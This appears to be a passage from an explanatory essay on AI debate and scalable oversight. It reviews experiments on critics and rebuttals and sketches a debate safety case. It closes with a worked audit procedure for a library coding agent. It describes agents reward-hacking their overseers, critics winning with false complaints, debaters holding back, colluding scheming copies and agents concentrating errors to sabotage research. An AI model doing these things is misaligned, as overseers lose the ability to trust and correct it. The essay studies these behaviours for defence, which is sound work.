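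Without a critic, choosing the programs the overseer liked best lowered accuracy. With a critic, it raised accuracy. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programs and puzzles but reduced it on Lean proofs. To check whether debate helped only by giving the agent's side more text, the group let the agent think for as many tokens as the longest debates used. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean proofs.

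Selecting harsher critiques made almost no difference to the agent's accuracy. An ordinary critic with suitable instructions gave most of the benefit. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the overseer's scores over many critiques helped a lot, but picking the most damaging critique helped very little, except on programs when the agent could also reply.

In one of the group's examples, a critique persuaded the overseer with a wrong calculation. The program under review used a formula for the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a network. The critic tested it on a network with a centre and two neighbours. The formula gives 6 steps and the critic calculated 4, but the true average is 5, because a walker starting at the centre takes two steps to reach one neighbour and return, then three more on average to reach the other. The overseer's confidence in the program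 was 59% after a weaker critique and zero after this one. The program does fail on this input, so the overseer was right to reject it, but selection rewarded the critique for its confidence as much as its accuracy.

Arcadia Alignment stress that their null result on selecting critiques is inconclusive, because the estimates grow noisier as selection gets stronger. The result also conflicts with a preliminary one from Kenton and colleagues, who tried frozen critics in real training, found them no better than the baseline, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the agent. The results may differ because best-of-*n* only chooses among answers the agent already writes, one question at a time, while an agent in training has thousands of problems on which to discover what a fixed critic never objects to. This explanation is a guess, since neither team has run both methods on the same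 models and questions.

### Why a weak overseer may gain in training and not on fixed answers

In the training experiments, weaker overseers had the most to gain from a critic or a rebuttal. But on fixed answers, several weak overseers gained nothing. Two of the five pairs tested by Elasky and colleagues showed no benefit, and a small Gemma model tested by Carro and colleagues became less accurate after reading a debate. At least four differences between the studies could explain why the results differ.

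The first is what they measured. A test on fixed answers counts correct verdicts, while a training experiment shows what many thousands of verdicts do to the agent. The invented test report illustrates how different the results can be. Suppose a critic exposes the report one time in ten, so that the overseer approves it 90% of the time instead of always. In a test on 1,000 patches that contains one such report, hardly anyone would notice the improvement. In training it would reverse the outcome, because the report now receives an average reward of 0.90 and honest work still receives 0.95. After 150 rounds, almost every patch would be correct, instead of 21%. But if the critic's false alarms pushed the approval rate for honest patches below 90%, training would favor the invented report again.

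This account fits the baseline's rise and fall in the study by Kenton and colleagues, but nobody has tested it. To test it directly, researchers could save the agent's solutions from several stages of training and have the same overseer judge each set with and without a critique. If the account is correct, the critique should help little on the early solutions and a lot on the late ones. The published comparison can't show this, because the baseline and debate overseers judged solutions from different agents.

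The overseers in these studies are also weak in different ways. The weakened Flash Lite kept everything it had learned and lost only the room to reason, so a critic that had done the reasoning could supply what was missing. Llama 3.1 8B and the small Gemma model are less capable overall and may not be able to follow a good objection. That would explain the small Gemma model's failure, but it fits less well with debate's success in training against Llama. Training agents against both kinds of overseer, matched for error rate on the same answers, would test this explanation.

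The third difference is how much better the critic was than the overseer. Elasky and colleagues found gains only where the critic was the better judge of answers and the overseer checked its claims. Taking away Flash Lite's reasoning probably widened the critic's advantage, so the critic may well have been the better judge in training too. The overseer apparently did not check the critic's claims when there was a single critique, since the critic's bluffs worked. It may have checked them better when there was a rebuttal, because it then went back to the mathematics. Kenton and colleagues did not measure either condition, so this is an interpretation of their transcripts.

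Finally, the debaters being trained had practice in debate. Elasky and colleagues used models with no such training and found that rebuttals barely changed the verdicts, but they did not study the value of rebuttals during training. Practice might make rebuttals useful, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because in Arcadia's results rebuttals helped on programs and puzzles without any training or selection.

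The size of the gain from debate also depends on how badly the overseer does without help. In the mathematics experiments, a weak overseer's baseline collapsed sooner, so debate had more room to improve on it. Even with a rebuttal, the weakened overseer only approached what the normal overseer achieved with one critique. For the library, letting the overseer reason for longer might therefore achieve as much as another round of debate, but Kenton and colleagues did not compare the two at equal compute.

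## Choosing an arrangement for near-term systems

People who accept the same experimental results still disagree about how to oversee the next few generations of agents. Some would keep direct oversight for as long as it works. Others want developers to start using debate now, while mistakes still do little harm. Some critics think debate does little to address scheming, the danger that worries them most. An agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Reward hacking alone doesn't count, because an agent can learn to exploit an overseer's errors without any longer-term plan.

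### Keeping direct oversight while it works

Direct oversight has a practical advantage over debate because it has fewer parts that can go wrong. A debate needs a critic, instructions for the critic, limits on how much the critic may write, and audits of both the critic's objections and the agent's work. In the experiments on finished answers, a full debate added little when the agent was no better than its overseer.

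Irving and colleagues designed debate for supervising systems far more capable than their overseers. People may never need to supervise such systems themselves if they can first build one that is just capable enough to take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. That system would then help align its successors. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, considers this a "much easier" target than aligning systems smarter than people.

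Human experts could still check much of the work of a system at roughly their own level, so direct oversight might be enough to reach that target. Leike describes the target but doesn't say what kind of oversight would reach it. In January 2026 he conceded that alignment was still "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman.

Sceptics reply that nobody can reliably build specific goals into a weak system either, so aiming for less capability does not remove the problem. Supporters answer that the system only needs to avoid scheming and make an honest effort on open-ended work that people find hard to check, not to have perfect values. But even this easier target is hard to oversee, because an overseer deciding alone is least reliable on that kind of work.

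Current models already show a mild version of the difficulty. Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that the model had not mentioned but identified immediately when asked. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, explains that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out faults in their own work, because doing so lowers their reward. This suggests that the librarian could supplement direct oversight by asking the agent, in a fresh conversation, what is wrong with its patch, and then testing whatever it names. This takes only one more model call, but it won't reveal a fault that the agent can't see.

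### Using debate before it is needed

A developer who waits until direct oversight visibly fails may act too late, because the reward can keep rising while accuracy falls. This happened when Kenton and colleagues trained an agent on an unaided overseer's verdicts.

Debate also needs more testing. In a comment on the problem of obfuscated arguments, Irving says that later experiments on scalable oversight have been too underpowered to detect it. If so, the absence of such arguments in recent experiments is only weak evidence that debate avoids them. He hopes for more debate experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to probe the problem. Such work is easiest while people can still establish the correct verdicts independently.

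Agents are already doing research that is hard to check. Transformer reports that current models can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results, given a description and some supervision. Anthropic has built agents that design tests of new models and carry out open-ended investigations of them.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan to automate alignment research step by step, in which each generation of agents gathers evidence about whether the next is safe to deploy. They argue that the plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is scheming.

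Their argument depends on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a large model in daily use, as opposed to checking that the experiment's code runs. Jobs that look clear-cut involve similar decisions. For instance, an agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret the results.

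Training an agent on reviewers' approval does not remove the errors that reviewers tend to miss, some of which may not resemble human mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

The assessment can also be wrong when every piece of research in it is right. Suppose ten papers each make it twice as likely that a new agent is safe, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance that the agent is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there is still a 10% chance that the theory is false and the papers are worthless, the chance of scheming is

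$$0.9\times 0.1\% + 0.1\times 50\% \approx 5\%$$

which is about fifty times higher. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the mistake. A mistaken safety assessment could put a misaligned system into use first.

This is a good reason not to rely on human approval alone for such research, but a weaker reason to rely on debate. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate breaks a question into smaller ones, some of which still require judgments that experts disagree on. Existing protocols also have no satisfactory way to combine answers that share an uncertainty. For example, ten debates could reach the right verdict on ten papers without examining the theory the papers share.

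Most of this doesn't apply yet to an agent that repairs a library's notice program, because the librarian can count the notices and replace a patch if it's wrong.

### What a safety case for debate would need

Buhl and colleagues sketch the safety case a developer would need in order to rely on debate. In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why a system can be used safely in one particular setting, and backs the reasoning with evidence. Their setting is an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, on questions that would take a person about one to three working weeks. It runs for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

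The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well are honest, so the agent is wrong in only a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because the company keeps putting the agent's answers and actions to debate and retraining it on the results.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

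The main gap in the first claim is exploration hacking. Training can only reinforce behaviour that an agent tries, so a debater that never uses a strong argument will never learn to use it. A debater might hold back to keep people from learning something. The developer therefore needs evidence that the debaters aren't passing up much reward. One idea is to hold one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward barely falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind.

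The second claim holds only if obfuscated arguments don't win under the protocol and the human judges' systematic errors are limited. Good human judgment is expected to be among the hardest parts to secure.

The last two claims hold only if the stakes are low. In the definition that Buhl and colleagues take from Paul Christiano, ρ is the most that a single decision can cost compared with what an aligned system would have done, and *k* is the delay before retraining, counted here in decisions. The stakes are low if ρ*k* is small relative to everything at risk. If training leaves an error rate of ε′, the total loss over *T* decisions is at most of the order of

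$$\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\,\varepsilon' T$$

Dividing by *T* gives the average loss per decision, ρ*k*/√*T* + ρε′. The first term shrinks as the agent makes more decisions and the company corrects it, but the second stays constant. An imperfect training signal therefore adds a permanent loss to the average, proportional to the harm that one decision can do.

In the library, a bad notice patch might take at most five hours to fix. If the library retrains its agent after every 60 patches, it can lose at most 300 hours to repairs before the agent is corrected, and in practice far less. But a single bad patch to the login page could expose every member's address, and retraining the agent the next day would not undo that.

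The fourth claim depends on the number of wrong actions in a run. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and an average of ten (0.1%) are wrong. If sabotaging a piece of research without detection takes at least 50 wrong actions, one run is unlikely to contain enough. The argument fails if five are enough, or if the agent can coordinate across several runs. It also requires evidence about how errors are distributed across runs, because an average of ten per run could mean 100 in one run out of ten, and a scheming agent would have a reason to concentrate them.

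Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. They still think it is worth pursuing because some important uses could be low-stakes, such as alignment research by an early system under careful restrictions.

### Whether debate deals with scheming

Some researchers doubt that any work of this kind will be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could cause a catastrophe, debated Irving, now chief scientist at a new organisation called Resolution, at a conference in August 2026. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said he expects aligning superhuman AI to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim is about alignment in general, so it counts against relying on direct oversight as much as against relying on debate.

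Critics of debate object that it exposes a deceptive agent only if the other debater tries its best to expose it. Giving that debater access to the agent's internal workings may make it able to do so, but not willing. If developers knew how to make a model reliably try its best to expose deception, the critics say, they would already know how to make a model do what they want. Two copies of a scheming model might instead cooperate by not pointing out each other's worst faults.

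Defenders of debate reply that if the debaters explore enough, a debater that holds back will lose to one that doesn't, and training will remove the habit. Even a schemer then has to argue as convincingly as it can on most questions. With two such debaters and a well-trained judge, defenders expect debate to be adequate for low-stakes work with agents slightly more capable than people. They add that debate only has to work long enough to align a system that can help align the next one.

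The critics answer that nobody can tell in advance where "long enough" ends. They know of no research that would show when debate is about to fail catastrophically, and they think a dangerous capability might occasionally appear suddenly. Defenders think experiments could provide some warning. Researchers could train agents to sabotage research in a field where the right answers are known, and see whether debate and other precautions catch the sabotage.

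Such an experiment would show whether debate catches sabotage by agents trained to sabotage. It would be weaker evidence about a capable agent that behaves well in every test and waits for a rare opportunity. The defenders' argument covers most questions, but such an agent needs only a few, so the argument supports low-stakes uses and not high-stakes ones.

For weakly capable agents, scheming matters less to the choice of arrangement. Bowkis and colleagues observe that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because their intentions appear in their written reasoning or their actions are obviously deceptive. A schemer that could get past a debate could probably also get past a lone overseer. The risk of scheming is therefore mainly a reason to limit the damage the agent can do, whoever judges its work.

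### A procedure based on audits

The following procedure draws together the evidence and arguments above. It isn't a published standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It starts with the cheapest arrangement and adds a second AI system only when expert audits give a reason to.

| Arrangement | Adopt it when | It costs | Leave it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct oversight with expert audits | the overseer has passed a test on this agent's work, and no single wrong approval would be disastrous | expert hours for each audit | too many accepted answers are wrong, or reward rises while audited correctness falls |
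| One independent critique | an audit has raised the alarm, and the critic finds enough of the faults that the experts found | another model's reading of every answer, and time spent on false complaints | the overseer believes complaints without checking them, or the next audit shows no improvement |
| Debate with a rebuttal | false complaints are leading the overseer to reject right answers, or one message is too short to settle the dispute | more model calls, more for the overseer to read, slower training | rebuttals don't improve the verdicts on audited answers |

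The most important trigger for changing the arrangement is a reward that rises while audited correctness falls on the same tasks. This pattern probably means the agent is learning to exploit its overseer. Either figure alone is ambiguous, because reward also rises when training succeeds and correctness can fall when tasks get harder.

When this happens, the developer should stop training before changing the oversight, and go back to an earlier version of the agent. The developer should then check what the wrong answers have in common. If most of them claim that tests passed, the overseer may only need the ability to run the tests, which is simpler than adding a critic.

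The audits have to stay out of training, because an agent rewarded on the experts' verdicts can learn to fool the experts too. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. So if the experts see less cheating after the developer penalises it, they should vary their methods before concluding that the agent has stopped cheating.

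Audits are less useful where the experts' own judgment is unreliable. For such work, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on completed research projects that are too recent for the agent to have learned the results in training. Evaluators can then compare the agent's conclusions with the known results. Bowkis and colleagues also list ways to improve human judgment, such as training the judges and requiring agents to point out the important decisions in their work. These methods are worth trying before debate, although Bowkis and colleagues don't expect them to be enough for the hardest tasks.

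A developer can start practising with a critic before needing one. Running the critic on the answers in each audit takes only a few hundred model calls, and the developer can immediately see from the experts' verdicts which criticisms were right.

### A worked audit

Suppose a group of libraries shares a coding agent. A language-model overseer accepts about 1,000 of its patches a month, and the libraries also train the agent on the overseer's verdicts. Experts audit a random 200 of the accepted patches and find 20 of them wrong, which is 10%. The 95% margin of error is

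$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{200}}\approx 4.2 \text{ points}$$

so the true rate is probably between 6% and 14%. At 30 minutes per patch, the audit takes 100 hours.

The libraries spend about 30 minutes noticing and repairing each wrong patch, or 50 hours a month for 100 wrong patches. To see whether a critic would help, they run a model from another developer on the 200 audited patches. It finds the fault in 12 of the 20 wrong patches and makes a false complaint about 36 of the 180 right ones. The overseer might believe false complaints, so a programmer would spend ten minutes checking each complaint.

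Over a month, the critic would make 60 true complaints and 180 false ones. Checking them all would take 40 hours but save only 30 hours of repairs, so the libraries keep direct oversight.

In general, let *w* be the share of accepted answers that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the critic catches, and *f* the share of right answers it complains about. Let *t* be the time needed to check a complaint and *L* the time lost to each wrong answer that gets through. As long as *L* is larger than *t*, a critique saves time if

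$$w > \frac{f\,t}{f\,t+d\,(L-t)}$$

For the libraries, *d* is 0.6, *f* is 0.2, *t* is 10 minutes and *L* is 30 minutes, so the threshold is 2/14, about 14%. This figure is rough because 12 out of 20 is a small sample. The threshold is 11% if the critic really catches 80% of the faults, and 20% if it catches only 40%. The formula also ignores what the critic costs to run and assumes that the programmer judges every complaint correctly.

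Three months later, the average reward has risen from 0.78 to 0.90. The experts audit another 200 accepted patches for the same kinds of task and find 40 wrong, or 20%, with a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points. If the error rate had not changed, chance would produce a difference this large only about once in 200 times. Correctness has fallen while the reward has risen, so the libraries stop training.

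The critic is now worth using as well. It finds the fault in 24 of the 40 wrong patches and complains about 32 of the 160 right ones, the same rates as before. If the libraries kept using this version of the agent, the critic would make 280 complaints a month. Checking them would take about 47 hours and save 60 hours.

The rise from 10% to 20% takes up an extra 50 hours a month at the libraries, so finding and reversing it makes up for a 100-hour audit in two months. A saving of 13 hours a month alone would not justify the audit.

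A smaller audit could have missed the change. If the experts had checked only 50 patches each time, taking 25 hours, they could not have distinguished 10% from 20% with any confidence. Even with 200 patches, a rise from 10% to 14% could easily be due to chance. In that case, auditing more patches would be better than changing the arrangement.

Suppose the libraries resume training from an earlier version of the agent, with the critic in place. To save the programmer's time, they let the overseer settle the complaints itself, and they train the critic on the results. The next audit finds that only 9% of accepted patches are wrong. An audit of accepted patches can't show how many good ones the overseer has rejected, so the experts also check 100 rejected patches, which takes another 50 hours. They find that 45 were right, up from 15 out of 100 before the libraries added the critic, because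 the critic has learned to win with false complaints.

A rebuttal is worth trying in this case. The agent answers the complaints about those 100 patches, and the overseer judges them again. Suppose the overseer now accepts 30 of the 45 right patches and only five of the 55 wrong ones. The rebuttals help it tell right patches from wrong ones, so the libraries can move to a full debate and check it with another audit. If the overseer instead accepts 30 of the right patches and 35 of the wrong ones, it is mostly siding with whoever spoke last, and the libraries should drop the rebuttal and go back to having the programmer check complaints.

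### How the stakes move the threshold

The libraries' threshold of 14% depends on a wrong patch wasting only half an hour. With the same critic, the threshold falls quickly as mistakes become more serious.

| Time lost to each wrong answer | Share of wrong answers above which a critique saves time |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 14.3% |
| 2 hours | 2.9% |
| 10 hours | 0.6% |

If a wrong patch wastes two hours, the 10% error rate in the first audit is already well above the threshold, so the libraries should add the critic at once instead of waiting for the rate to double. If it wastes ten hours, even an audit that found all 200 patches correct would not justify leaving the critic out, because the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, more than twice the threshold. In that case, the libraries should add the critic from the start and use the audits to check that it helps.

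A threshold in hours doesn't work for the login page, because one bad patch could do harm that no saving elsewhere would make up for. Debate might lower the risk, but the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch doesn't cover such uses. They suggest having the agent propose many candidate actions and debating them before any takes effect, but they think this would close only part of the gap. Until something better is available, the libraries should have a security specialist check every login patch, or not give that work to the agent.

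The stakes can be higher than they seem. A mistake in one experiment on a new model may only mean repeating a day's work. But if a company later relies on that experiment to decide that the model is safe to release, the same mistake could contribute to a disaster. The company should set the threshold by the most serious decision that will depend on the answer, even if the overseer sees only a small piece of code.
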